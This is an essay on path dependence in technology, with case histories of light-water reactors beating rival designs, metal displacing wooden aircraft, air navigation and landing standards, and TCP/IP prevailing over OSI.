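Light-water reactors use ordinary water, which absorbs too many neutrons to work with natural uranium, only 0.7% of which is uranium-235. They need fuel enriched to a few per cent uranium-235. In a pressurised-water reactor, high pressure keeps the coolant liquid, and its heat boils a separate loop of water. In a boiling-water reactor, the coolant itself turns to steam and drives the turbine. Heavy water contains deuterium, a form of hydrogen that absorbs far fewer neutrons, but it is expensive to produce. A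 fast breeder uses neutrons at full speed to turn uranium-238, which makes up more than 99% of natural uranium, into plutonium. It can produce more fuel than it consumes.

### From submarines to power stations

Cowan's account begins with Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran the US Navy's reactor programme. Diesel engines need air, so a submarine with a reactor could stay underwater far longer than a diesel one. Rickover settled on pressurised water before some studies of the alternatives were complete. The navy also tried liquid sodium as a coolant in a second submarine, the *Seawolf*, but the reactor was unreliable and the navy replaced it. By the end of 1960 American shipyards had launched 13 nuclear ships and were building another 33.

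Light-water reactors moved from naval to civilian use because the government stopped work on a reactor for an aircraft carrier in 1953. Rickover then proposed a civilian plant that could still provide lessons for a future carrier. The Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled American nuclear research, wanted more research first but lost the argument. The 60-megawatt plant opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, and the commission paid most of the cost, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*. Milton Shaw, who led the Shippingport team, took charge of the commission's reactor development in 1964, according to Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*.

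Subsidies then helped light-water reactors spread to Europe. The United States supported reactor building through Euratom, the European nuclear community, but only for types that Americans had already tested. France had hoped that Euratom would spread the French gas-cooled design.

In December 1963 General Electric (GE) agreed to build a boiling-water plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price. It promised electricity at 0.4 cents a kilowatt-hour, 60% below the commission's estimate of the year before. This was a *turnkey* contract, in which the manufacturer pays for any cost overrun. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a report for the US Department of Energy, counts 14 turnkey plants. GE and its rival Westinghouse lost heavily on them and stopped offering such contracts in mid-1966, but utilities ordered another 44 plants over the next year and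 a half, bearing the risk of overruns themselves. Cowan adds that Americans took Europe's interest in light water as a sign of its quality, and Europeans took the American orders the same way.

The last step in the argument is that builders learned from experience. Cowan cites an estimate that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and completing the second cut it by another 4%. By the time other designs were ready for the market, light water's builders had too much experience for newcomers to catch up.

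Learning cannot explain most of the early orders, because utilities placed them when there was little operating experience to learn from. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the reactors that utilities ordered that year averaged 926 megawatts. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts, equivalent to about 75 reactors of that average size, by the time the first full-scale plants opened.

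Costs did not fall afterwards either. Plants that opened after 1975 took more than twice as long to build as earlier ones, and those that opened after 1985 cost more than three times as much. A government analysis that Gillespie and colleagues reproduce found no statistically clear saving from hiring a more experienced contractor. Learning may still have lowered costs while larger plants and stricter safety rules raised them by at least as much. The fixed prices and the expectations they created probably did more than proven savings to give light-water reactors a lead their rivals could not overcome.

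### Whether another design could have won

The navy itself chose pressurised water largely for technical reasons. A submarine reactor has to be compact, and sodium reacts violently with water. Most Soviet nuclear submarines also used pressurised water, and Soviet engineers were building power stations of that type by 1964.

The move from submarines to power stations could more easily have gone differently. If the carrier project had survived, or the commission had prevailed, Shippingport would have come later or used another design. But light water had a second route into the market. The commission began testing boiling-water reactors in Idaho in 1953, and GE's design for Oyster Creek came from that work rather than from a submarine reactor. Cancelling Shippingport would therefore have reduced light water's lead, but light water would still have been a competitor.

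Other countries started with different designs. John Lindberg notes in Nuclear Engineering International that in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. Operators could refuel gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors without shutting them down, which made them suitable for producing plutonium for weapons. The design of a country's first power reactors therefore depended partly on whether its military wanted plutonium or submarine reactors.

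Britain and France each built gas-graphite reactors with strong government support, so their experience is close to a rerun of the competition from a different starting point. Both eventually turned to light water. France did so in 1969, after its state electricity company came to favour the American design on cost, and all 57 of its reactors now use pressurised water. Britain chose an improved gas-cooled reactor in 1965, but the first station it ordered did not supply electricity until 1983. Britain opened a pressurised-water plant in 1995, although eight of its nine reactors are still gas-cooled. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* quotes a 1978 book by Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, who date the last sale of a gas-graphite plant to 1967; ten years later no manufacturer offered one.

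The French and British trials were not independent of the American one, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that the outcome was inevitable, like a ball settling at the bottom of Ben-Menahem's bowl. France made its decision after American manufacturers had spent years advertising low prices, some of which they met only by taking losses. Nobody knows whether France would have switched if GE had charged the full cost of its plants.

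Canada is the best evidence that a rival could survive. It had plenty of uranium but no enrichment plant, so a reactor that ran on natural uranium suited Canada better than the United States. Its heavy-water design, CANDU, won steady orders from a public utility in Ontario and became the basis of India's programme. Bupp and Derian considered CANDU the only potential competitor left by the end of 1975. In Arthur's model, such differences between users can keep a market divided.

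The light-water reactor would probably have been one of the main designs in most plausible histories, because two superpowers developed it for their navies and the boiling-water version had separate origins. Its near-monopoly was more contingent. As late as 1963, Europe could realistically have kept gas-cooled reactors while Canada and India used heavy water and the United States used light water.

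### Whether light water was inferior

Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would bring the greatest net benefit if it were the one to survive. This definition is hard to apply because it requires knowing how each losing design would have performed after decades of development.

Part of Cowan's evidence is the *load factor*, a plant's actual output as a share of its maximum. Heavy-water reactors had a higher average than light-water reactors up to 1987, and Britain's improved gas-cooled reactors had performed very well since the mid-1980s. Cowan acknowledges that the averages do not adjust for differences in regulation. Light water looks much better if each country counts once, largely because of Belgium and Sweden, but it still trails heavy water. A high load factor doesn't guarantee cheap electricity, since a heavy-water plant needs hundreds of tonnes of expensive heavy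 water before it can start.

Early cost forecasts did not clearly favour any one reactor design. Theodore Stern's 1954 summary of cost studies, which Cowan cites, put electricity from a boiling-water reactor at 0.64 cents a kilowatt-hour, a fast breeder at 0.65, a pressurised-water reactor at 0.68 and a sodium-cooled graphite reactor at 1.03. Stern warned that even the gap between the cheapest and the most expensive might fall within the margin of uncertainty.

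Gillespie and colleagues argue that light water then worked better in practice than the alternatives. The sodium-cooled graphite reactor built at Hallam, Nebraska, under the commission's demonstration programme had so many engineering problems that the commission abandoned the design in 1964. Heavy-water projects ran late, and the Fermi fast breeder near Detroit suffered a core meltdown in 1966. Light-water plants were more reliable and cheaper to run.

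The designs did not get equal trials, though. Of the 13 completed plants that Gillespie and colleagues list, eight used light water and the other five each used a different design, so every rival had only one attempt. Hallam's builders had also departed from the design of a smaller experimental reactor that worked. One of the eight light-water plants, Pathfinder, never entered commercial operation either, but the other seven showed that the basic design was sound.

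Cowan compares the choice between reactor designs to a slot machine with several arms, which pay out at different unknown rates. The player learns about an arm only by pulling it. Suppose design A costs 6.4 units per plant, while design B will cost either 5 or 9, with equal odds. A utility that wants one plant expects B to cost 7, so it buys A. An industry that will build a hundred plants should try B once, because the trial costs an extra 0.6 on average and has an even chance of saving 1.4 on each of the other 99. But no single utility gains enough to pay for that trial. And if a badly built first plant makes a good design look expensive, utilities may never try it again.

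The evidence does not establish whether light water was the best design. Its adoption is at most a case of what Liebowitz and Margolis call second-degree path dependence, since nobody in 1963 had the information to identify a better reactor. Atomic Insights summarises a different criticism by Bupp and Derian, that the industry settled on one technology too early and then scaled it up too fast. That criticism is easier to defend because it holds even if light water was the best design. Utilities committed to dozens of large plants before anyone knew what one cost to build and run.

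### The lock-in today

The table combines counts of reactors by type from three International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sources: *In Operation & Suspended Operation Reactors*, as of July 2026; *Under Construction Reactors* (2025), as of December 2025; and *Permanent Shutdown Reactors*.

| Type | Operating | Share of operating capacity | Under construction | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | 353 | 90.3% | 57 | 125 |
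| Pressurised heavy water | 46 | 6.4% | 1 | 12 |
| Water-cooled graphite (Soviet) | 7 | 1.7% | 0 | 14 |
| Gas-cooled graphite | 8 | 1.2% | 0 | 44 |
| Fast breeder | 2 | 0.4% | 4 | 8 |
| High-temperature gas-cooled | 1 | Under 0.1% | 0 | 4 |

All 94 American power reactors use light water, and even Canada is now building a boiling-water reactor, at Darlington in Ontario. Control of the technology has changed much more than its design. Chinese and Russian designs accounted for 94% of reactor construction starts in the past decade, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). The industry still knows little about some alternatives because it has operated only ten fast breeders and five high-temperature gas-cooled reactors for power, compared with more than 470 light-water reactors.

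China has gone furthest in testing those alternatives. Its HTR-PM, a helium-cooled high-temperature reactor, began commercial operation in December 2023, according to Japan's nuclear industry association, JAIF (2026). The World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* lists November 6, 2026 as the construction start for a larger version at Xuwei. China is also building 600-megawatt sodium-cooled fast reactors and has completed a standard design for a 1,200-megawatt commercial model, as 钛媒体's *中国商用钠冷快堆CFR1000完成标准设计* (2026) reported in August.

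In a *molten-salt* reactor, the fuel is dissolved in hot liquid salt, which is also the coolant. The Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee started an experimental one in 1965, but the United States never built a larger version. China's experimental reactor in Gansu province, which produces 2 megawatts of heat, reached full power in June 2024 and is the only one of its kind in operation. The Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒's *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電* (2026) describes plans for a 10-megawatt research reactor and then a 100-megawatt demonstration plant by about 2035. Engineers still have to show that pipes and vessels can withstand decades of radiation and corrosive salt at 600 to 700°C.

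The American projects are at an earlier stage. TerraPower officially began construction of Natrium, a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, in April 2026. Its main contractor, Bechtel, left the project in September, as World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026) reported. TerraPower still expects the plant to enter service in 2031.

On November 9, 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of four Xe-100 gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical plant in Texas. *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow’s Xe-100 HTGR* (Patel, 2026) reports that it was the first such permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly six decades. The reactors would supply heat as well as electricity, so they need not compete with light-water reactors on the price of electricity alone. Lindberg identifies such niche markets as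 one way out of lock-in. But *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction* (Martucci, 2026) reports that Dow will not make its final decision before 2028 and that the plant will not be finished until well into the 2030s.

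## Case history: aircraft materials and air navigation standards

The American armed forces kept funding metal aeroplanes through years of disappointing results, whereas most of the light-water reactor's rivals had a single trial each. By the mid-1930s metal had displaced wood in American combat aircraft and larger airliners. In *Wings of Wood, Wings of Metal* (1999), the historian Eric Schatzberg argues that military engineers had little evidence that metal was better, and that they favoured it because they associated metal with progress and wood with old-fashioned crafts.

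### The engineering case for metal

Manufacturers built most of the 170,000 aeroplanes of the First World War from wooden frames covered in fabric. In 1920 an all-metal passenger plane by the German designer Hugo Junkers caused great excitement in the United States. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's research agency, declared that "in the future all large airplanes must necessarily be constructed of metal". It argued that metal doesn't splinter, has more predictable properties and is available in large quantities. The Post Office bought six of the planes, but a faulty fuel system caused fires in flight. Within months the Post Office had lost two, and it sold the other four at a huge loss, as the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Metal-Skinned Aircraft* recounts.

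The main difficulty was weight. Thin metal buckles when compressed, like a sheet of paper when someone pushes its ends together. The load at which a flat panel buckles rises with the material's stiffness $E$ and with the cube of the panel's thickness. For a given size and load, the panel's weight is therefore proportional to

$\frac{\rho}{E^{1/3}}$

where $\rho$ is the material's density. Steel is nearly 20 times as stiff as spruce but also nearly 20 times as dense, and only the cube root of the stiffness helps. With typical values, a spruce panel compressed along the grain weighs about a seventh as much as a steel one and less than a third as much as an aluminium one. Engineers could stiffen thin metal with curves, ribs and rivets, but these made it expensive.

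Early results with metal were poor. The Gallaudet DB-1, an experimental bomber of the early 1920s, weighed 5,969 pounds instead of the intended 3,800, according to *Lessons from the Past* (Malaznik, 2010). *Symbolic Culture and Technological Change* (Schatzberg, 2003) reports that the US Army and Navy spent about $2 million on metal prototypes in those years without getting one satisfactory model. Henry Ford then applied his car company's expertise to metal airliners, but never brought their cost close to that of wood-and-steel planes. A 1929 textbook still put metal wings at 25 to 36% heavier than wooden ones, though a few manufacturers had closed the gap by then. In 1930 only 5% of the aircraft in American production were all metal.

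### Unequal research

Between 1925 and 1927 the Army tested 65 designs for a *spar*, the main beam inside a wing, all meant to carry the same loads. Only 15 were wooden, while 42 were aluminium and 8 were steel. Malaznik points out that weights varied widely between designs in the same material, so a material's prospects depended partly on how many designs engineers tried in it.

Engineers also responded differently to each material's defects. In 1925 the US Bureau of Standards found that duralumin, the usual aluminium alloy for aircraft, could turn brittle inside while its surface looked sound. No American aeroplane then in production relied on it, so giving it up would have cost manufacturers little. Instead, the bureau and the aluminium producer Alcoa began an urgent research programme, and soon found that a coating of pure aluminium protected the alloy well. In 1930 the engineer Joseph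 Newell joked that "for durability and dependability I'll have my all-metal airplanes made of wood".

Wood's comparable weakness was glue that deteriorated in damp conditions. In March 1931 a wing broke off a wooden-winged Fokker airliner over Kansas, killing the football coach Knute Rockne and seven others. The government banned 35 Fokkers from carrying passengers until it had inspected them. The discovery of decayed glue in the wing joints damaged confidence in wooden aircraft generally, although Malaznik does not consider the glue the primary cause of the crash. Synthetic resin glues could resist damp far better. Schatzberg treats them and load-bearing plywood skins as promising alternatives that American engineers neglected.

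The streamlined aeroplane did not depend on metal either. In *Wood to Metal*, Jakab (1999) found that many of the structural ideas behind 1930s airliners arose independently of metal, and often appeared first in wood. For example, the French Deperdussin racer of 1912 had a smooth shell of moulded veneer and was the fastest aeroplane of its day. As late as December 1933, a British engineering journal ran an editorial, *The Oldest Structural Material* (1933), on the revival of interest in wooden aeroplanes.

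According to a summary in R&D Today, Schatzberg reasoned that engineers guided only by technical evidence would have pursued both materials about equally. That does not quite follow, because a sensible research budget depends on how much each option might improve as well as how good it is now. NACA's prediction was about large aeroplanes, which hardly existed in 1920. But nobody then knew how far either material could improve, which was a reason to test both seriously. Meyer (2022), in *The DNA of Flight*, agrees with Schatzberg that engineers committed to metal long before the data justified it, but is less interested in whether they turned out to be right.

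### Wooden aircraft in the Second World War

Wartime shortages of aluminium led countries to try wood again, with differing results. Britain had the greatest success with the de Havilland Mosquito, a twin-engined bomber made mostly of spruce, birch plywood and balsa. In 1941 it was one of the fastest aircraft in service, and factories built 7,781 of them.

The Mosquito was nearly never built. Geoffrey de Havilland proposed a fast wooden bomber in 1938, arguing that a war would make metal scarce but leave enough wood. The Air Ministry showed little interest and asked his company to make wings for other firms' bombers. In 1940 Lord Beaverbrook, the minister for aircraft production, told Air Marshal Wilfrid Freeman that work on the Mosquito should stop, but Freeman ignored him. Work halted briefly that summer and resumed after the company promised 50 aircraft by the end of 1941. With a less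 stubborn official in Freeman's post, historians might have had much weaker evidence that wood could still compete with metal.

Canada also did well with wooden aircraft, and de Havilland's Canadian company built more than 1,100 Mosquitos. Galison and Roland, in *Atmospheric Flight in the Twentieth Century* (2000), summarise Schatzberg's view that Canadians preferred wood for reasons as nationalistic as the American reasons for preferring metal. But Canada also had vast forests, and the Government of Canada's *The Second World War (1939-1945)* notes that spruce and plywood were less scarce and less tightly regulated than other aircraft materials. Comparing Canada with the United States therefore can't separate national feeling from these practical advantages.

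American attempts to build wooden combat and transport aircraft mostly failed. The Army cancelled the Curtiss C-76, a wooden transport, in 1943 after a fatal crash. Bell built only two XP-77s, small wooden fighters with 520-horsepower engines. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Bell knew nothing about building wooden aeroplanes and badly misjudged how light it could make this one. De Havilland had built a wooden racer and a wooden airliner in the 1930s. The American failures may therefore be a result of the earlier neglect of wood, which would fit Arthur's model, rather than evidence that the neglect was wise.

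The Mosquito showed that a wooden aircraft could match the best metal ones of 1941, but not that wood was the better material. Much of its speed came from its two powerful Rolls-Royce engines and its lack of gun turrets. A metal aircraft with the same engines and equally smooth lines might have been just as fast.

### Whether metal would have won anyway

The best reply to Schatzberg is that wood's advantage shrank as aircraft grew. *Wood and Composite Construction*, a chapter of an old British service manual, says that wood had a clear weight advantage in light planes of up to about 2,000 pounds. In medium aircraft, wood was usually lighter, though much depended on how carefully engineers had designed the metal version. In larger aircraft, most engineers considered metal superior. Buckling helps explain this pattern. Bigger aircraft usually carry more load for their size, so they need thicker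 skins, which are less likely to buckle, and wood's greatest advantage, its resistance to buckling, matters less.

Aircraft did keep growing, and were already becoming larger and heavier by the mid-1930s, according to an Embry-Riddle textbook. Mowery (2015), in *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975*, found that since the 1950s airliners had improved more by carrying extra passengers than by flying faster. However, the size at which metal became better than wood was not fixed. A loaded Mosquito, which was built mostly of wood, weighed about 20,000 pounds, as much as a large bomber of the early 1930s. Howard Hughes's much larger wooden flying boat, with a wingspan of 320 feet, flew only once, for about a mile in 1947.

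The British manual also gives reasons for choosing metal that were unrelated to symbolism. Britain had to import suitable timber, which would be a serious handicap if it suddenly needed many aircraft. Wooden structures were also expensive to maintain in the tropics, where damp damaged the glue. When several Mosquitos broke up in India in 1944, investigators disagreed about whether the climate or poor workmanship was to blame. Wooden aircraft were cheaper to make, except in very large quantities.

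After the war, even the firms that knew wood best turned to metal for important new designs. De Havilland built its Comet jet airliner of 1949 from aluminium, and its Canadian subsidiary chose metal for a trainer and a bush plane. These companies had no reason to think of wood as backward, but by then metal had benefited from decades of research and production. Such development could make a large difference. According to Mowery, the cost of flying one seat for a mile in a twin-engined airliner fell from 7.5 cents in 1933 to 2.2 cents in 1956, though some of that improvement came from better engines, which would have helped a wooden airliner too.

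Metal would probably have become the main material for large airliners in nearly all plausible histories. How soon it did so, and how completely it replaced wood in smaller aircraft, were more contingent. If the American military had divided its research money more evenly between wood and metal, wood might have remained common in fighters and small airliners into the 1940s. Metal has since become less dominant. About half the weight of a Boeing 787 is composite material, mostly carbon fibre in resin, which resembles resin-bonded plywood more than sheet metal.

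### Radio beams or radar for landing

An airline can choose on its own what its aircraft are made of, but their radio receivers have to work with the equipment at every airport they use. Governments therefore agree on navigation standards, since 1947 through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. The first big choice was how to guide pilots to a runway hidden by cloud or fog.

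The *instrument landing system* (ILS) uses radio transmitters beside the runway. One transmitter sends two overlapping signals, the first stronger to the left of the runway's centreline and the second stronger to the right. A receiver in the aircraft compares them and moves a needle, which the pilot keeps centred. Another transmitter guides the aircraft's height in the same way, usually along a slope of about three degrees. American engineers developed the system from experiments that began in the late 1920s.

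The physicist Luis Alvarez led the development of *ground-controlled approach* at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's wartime radar laboratory. Radar beside the runway measures the aircraft's position, and a controller tells the pilot by radio to turn or change the rate of descent. The aircraft needs only an ordinary voice radio, but every approach requires a skilled team at the airport.

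Erik Conway's history *Blind Landings* (2006) covers both systems. In the United States, the civil aviation authority and the airlines wanted ILS, which left the pilot in charge of the landing. Private flyers preferred radar because they could use it without buying expensive receivers, and many military officers had seen it work well in the war. In 1948 an American planning committee recommended ILS as the main system, with radar as a supplement. ICAO made ILS the international standard in the late 1940s. The military kept using radar approaches, and controllers used them to guide many of the supply flights into Berlin during the Soviet blockade of 1948 and 1949.

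Aircraft could have landed in bad weather with either system, so the decision mainly affected who controlled the landing. A world standard based on radar would have given much of the responsibility for each landing to someone on the ground.

The chosen standard also gained a capability its designers had given up on. According to Conway, engineers first hoped to land aircraft without the pilot seeing the runway, but pilots did not trust radio guidance for the last few seconds. Early ILS therefore guided them only down to a height from which they could see the ground. British engineers later combined more accurate beams with autopilots, and in 1965 a British airliner made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers. The best ILS installations now allow landings in almost no visibility. Some eighty years after its adoption, ILS is still the main landing aid at large airports.

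### VOR/DME against Decca

The next dispute was about navigation between airports. The American system combined VOR (VHF omnidirectional range), which gives an aircraft's direction from a ground station, with DME (distance-measuring equipment), which gives its distance. A VOR station sends two signals whose timing differs according to the direction, so an aircraft due east of the station, a quarter of the way round the compass, receives them a quarter of a cycle apart. With DME, the aircraft sends a pulse and the station replies after a fixed delay of 50 microseconds. If the reply arrives 1,050 microseconds after the aircraft sent its pulse, the signals spent 1,000 microseconds travelling there and back, so the station is about 150 kilometres away.

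The British company Decca offered a system that ships had used since the war. A chain of stations, usually four, sent out synchronised low-frequency waves. The receiver compared the waves from two stations to place the aircraft on one curve, and those from another pair to place it on a second. The aircraft was where the curves crossed, and a moving chart could show the pilot this position.

Delegates to an ICAO meeting in Montreal chose between the two systems in early 1959. Britain argued that Decca was more accurate and worked at low altitude, where hills or the horizon block VOR signals. Decca also allowed aircraft to fly any route, whereas VOR encouraged them to fly from one station to the next. Supporters of VOR/DME replied that it was simpler to use and already covered much of the world, above all the United States. They also pointed out that Decca's pattern of curves repeated, so the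 receiver had to count the curves it crossed, and radio noise from a storm could make it lose count. A Decca standard would also have made the world's airlines depend heavily on one company.

The delegates chose VOR/DME, which is still in service 67 years later. But the United States is closing some VOR stations and keeping the rest mainly as a backup for satellite navigation. Ships and some helicopters kept using Decca until Britain switched off its stations in 2000.

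It is hard to say how close the decision was. If Britain had persuaded more countries to install Decca in the early 1950s, the delegates might have accepted two regional standards, as Japan did with its electricity frequencies. But the United States had already spent so much on VOR, and had so many of the world's airliners, that Decca was unlikely to replace it there. Decca's backers correctly predicted that pilots would want to fly direct routes. Airlines were later able to do so using onboard computers and then satellites, without changing the standard.

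### The microwave landing system

By the 1970s ILS was causing concern because it offered only one straight path to each runway, hangars and taxiing aircraft could distort its beams, and crowded regions were running short of radio channels. ICAO asked member countries for a replacement. Both leading candidates used microwaves, which allow smaller antennas and many more channels. Britain proposed a system that found an aircraft's angle from small shifts in frequency, while the United States and Australia proposed one with sweeping beams. In April 1978, after an acrimonious technical dispute, delegates voted for the sweeping-beam system.

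In this *microwave landing system* (MLS), a narrow beam sweeps across the approach area and back again. The aircraft measures the time $t$ between the two passes, and its angle from the runway's centreline is

$\theta = \frac{V(T_0 - t)}{2}$

Here $V$ is the speed of the sweep and $T_0$ is the interval on the centreline. At 20,000 degrees a second, an interval 100 microseconds shorter than $T_0$ means the aircraft is one degree to one side of the centreline. A second beam sweeps up and down to measure the vertical angle. Because the aircraft can measure its angle anywhere in a wide area, it can follow a curved path around a city or a mountain.

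ICAO planned for MLS to replace ILS by 1998, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected to install more than a thousand. Airlines were reluctant to buy new receivers before many airports had MLS, and airports had little reason to install it before many aircraft could use it. ILS still worked, and manufacturers kept improving it. Meanwhile, the US military was completing the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites were expected to provide guidance at every runway without transmitters at each one. The FAA stopped developing MLS for low-visibility landings in 1994. In 1995 ICAO abandoned the compulsory changeover, 17 years after the vote. London's Heathrow was one of the few large airports where airliners regularly used MLS.

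The same organisation made the 1959 and 1978 decisions, so its authority can't explain why only one of them lasted. In 1959 the delegates confirmed a system that its largest group of users had already bought. In 1978 they asked airlines and airports to replace equipment that worked, for benefits that depended on everyone else doing the same. The slow timetable also gave GPS time to appear as a rival. If GPS had arrived ten years later, MLS might well have become common, so the failure of MLS was more contingent than the survival of VOR/DME.

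Satellite navigation has not replaced ILS either. GPS needs correction signals to guide an aircraft safely near the ground, and jamming can disrupt it over a wide area. Many airliners now carry a receiver that works with both ILS and satellites. Like the rotary converter, this receiver helps the new system spread while keeping the old one in use.

### Altitude in feet

Most pilots measure altitude in feet, including those from countries that use metres for everything else. The foot has no technical advantage. Controllers commonly keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically, and 300 metres, or 984 feet, would do almost as well. Feet became the usual unit because American and British manufacturers and airlines dominated early international aviation. Since the choice does little harm, this is first-degree path dependence in Liebowitz and Margolis's terms.

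Switching would be risky as well as expensive. Aircraft that approach each other must use the same set of altitudes, so a country that changed alone would have to move traffic up or down at its borders. China, which uses metres, handles this with a conversion table. For example, when a controller assigns 10,400 metres, the pilot of a foreign airliner flies at 34,100 feet.

ICAO's official unit of altitude is the metre. Its rules allow feet as a temporary alternative, but ICAO has never set a date for ending their use. Russia, a metric country whose pilots had measured altitude in metres since Soviet times, switched to feet for high-altitude flights in 2011 to match its neighbours.

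## Case history: computer networks and the internet

Most governments endorsed a computer networking standard called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) before anyone had finished it, whereas the delegates who chose VOR/DME for air navigation in 1959 endorsed a system that many airlines already used. OSI lost to TCP/IP, which American researchers had developed for their own use.

### Packets, protocols and TCP/IP

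A telephone exchange of the 1960s reserved a line for each call until someone hung up. That wastes capacity when computers exchange data in short bursts. *Packet switching* divides a message into small blocks, each labelled with its destination. Machines along the route forward each packet when they have room, and the receiving computer puts the packets back in order. Suppose 20 people each send data 5% of the time. They would need 20 reserved lines, but more than four people send at once only about one four-hundredth of the time. Shared capacity for four is therefore nearly always enough, and packets can wait when it isn't.

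A *protocol* is a set of rules for how such messages are formatted and what machines do with them. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each packet a numerical address and specifies how machines pass it towards that address, but does not guarantee that it will arrive. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) runs only on the computers at each end. It numbers the data so that the receiver can put it in order and the sender can resend anything that went missing. Because IP requires so little of a network, telephone lines, radio and satellites can all carry it.

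The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, needed this flexibility. In 1975 it had a packet-radio network around San Francisco Bay with four repeater stations and one computer. *inter networking* (2019) explains that the computers worth reaching were on the agency's older network, ARPANET, which used completely different protocols. In 1974, Robert Kahn and Vint Cerf had published a method for joining such networks.

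Packet switching had more than one inventor. Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation wanted a military command system that could survive a nuclear attack, while Donald Davies of Britain's National Physical Laboratory wanted a commercial data service. *Predicting the future* describes their work as independent and technically similar. Leslie (2013), in *Competing Histories of Technology*, prefers to call it collaboration, which fits what came next. Davies's group presented its work at the same 1967 conference as ARPA and helped persuade the agency to use packets. But Leslie also reports that Davies learned of Baran's proposal only the year after making his own, and that engineers in Spain independently designed a packet network by 1972. Packet switching would probably have arrived without any one of these people.

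### One network among many

Popular histories trace the internet to ARPANET, which connected its first computers in 1969. In *The History of the Internet*, Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz (2013) argue that ARPANET was one of many networks and not a particularly large one. An earlier version of their article (2005) lists an $8 billion air-defence system, airline reservation systems, bank networks and consumer services such as CompuServe. Quarterman's *networks summary* (1984), a handout for new users, gives approximate sizes for some American networks that year.

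| Network | Main users | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| DEC's internal network | Staff of one computer manufacturer | 2,000 |
| UUCP mail | Companies and universities, with no central control | 1,900 |
| All networks using TCP/IP | Military and researchers | Over 800 |
| ARPANET alone | Researchers | 180 |
| CSNET | Computer scientists | 100 |

Quarterman warned that the TCP/IP total was hard to judge because many local networks registered only one of their machines. Even so, ARPANET itself was less than a tenth the size of one company's private network.

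Most home users were on other systems too. In *Demography and Decentralization*, Driscoll (2020) counted more than 106,000 bulletin boards (small systems that people dialled by telephone) that operated in North America at some point between 1978 and 2001. In 1995 a survey found that 5.8 million American adults had direct internet access, while a trade magazine reported that America Online had 3.8 million subscribers and CompuServe had 3.5 million.

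Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz conclude that someone would probably have joined these networks together even without ARPANET. Quarterman's handout supports this conclusion because it lists ways to send mail between networks. A message from ARPANET to the university network BITNET, for example, went through a computer at Berkeley that rewrote the address. Such arrangements were awkward. DEC's network and UUCP shared a few dozen machine names, which caused serious routing problems.

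A shared protocol reduces the number of these arrangements. Ten networks need 45 translators if every pair has its own, but only ten if each network translates to a common protocol. Once one protocol had a lead, network effects would encourage newcomers to join it. Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz argue that historical accidents determined which protocol took the lead. Haverty (2012) suggests in *XEROX/PUP and Commercialization* that a rival could have won if its owner had promoted it better and the US government had not nurtured TCP, though the resulting internet might have been smaller, slower and more expensive.

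### TCP/IP against OSI

The rivalry between TCP/IP and OSI grew out of a disagreement about how packets should travel. In 1972 researchers from several countries formed a group, chaired by Cerf, to agree on an international standard. They favoured *datagrams*, packets that travel independently, which the French engineer Louis Pouzin had designed for a network called Cyclades. IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies preferred *virtual circuits*, in which the network sets up a connection before any data moves, as in a telephone call. The historian Andrew Russell attributes this preference partly to their wish to protect existing revenue (*OSI*, IEEE Spectrum, 2013).

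In 1975 the international committee for telecommunications standards, which telephone engineers dominated, rejected the group's datagram proposal as too risky and untested. Cerf resigned as the group's chairman and went to ARPA, where he and Kahn developed TCP/IP with the agency's own contractors. Many of the other members went on to work on OSI, which the International Organization for Standardization began in 1977 at Britain's suggestion. OSI divided networking into seven layers, from cables up to applications such as email, and committees wrote standards for each.

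By the mid-1980s, IBM, DEC, General Motors and governments across Europe, North America and Asia supported OSI. Almost every government outside the United States actively opposed the internet as a non-standard American technology, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). Even the US Defense Department accepted a 1985 recommendation to move to OSI. The Commerce Department then required OSI in all computers that federal agencies bought after August 1990.

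Russell blames OSI's failure on its openness. Any interested party could take part, so IBM's representatives could steer the discussions to suit their company, and delegates argued over minor wording, such as "will comply" versus "should comply". The computer and telephone engineers never settled their dispute about datagrams, so they included both designs, which made OSI larger and more complicated. Equipment makers also had to buy OSI's standards on paper, one copy at a time. TCP/IP was free, and ARPA had paid for versions that ran on popular operating systems such as Unix.

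ARPA could also order its contractors to adopt TCP/IP. On January 1, 1983 it stopped supporting ARPANET's old protocol, so contractors had to switch or lose their connection. In *OSI*, a mailing-list reply to Russell's article, Chiappa (2013) considers the article largely accurate but thinks it gives too little weight to the head start in users that TCP/IP gained this way. Private firms extended that lead. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) emphasises start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco, which sold equipment to large organisations that were already connecting their networks.

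OSI was further from winning than its list of supporters suggests. Its committees didn't publish their basic model until 1984, a year after ARPANET switched to TCP/IP. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI advocate, received a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" The delays came from conflicts of interest among OSI's members rather than from bad luck, so they would probably have occurred in most plausible histories.

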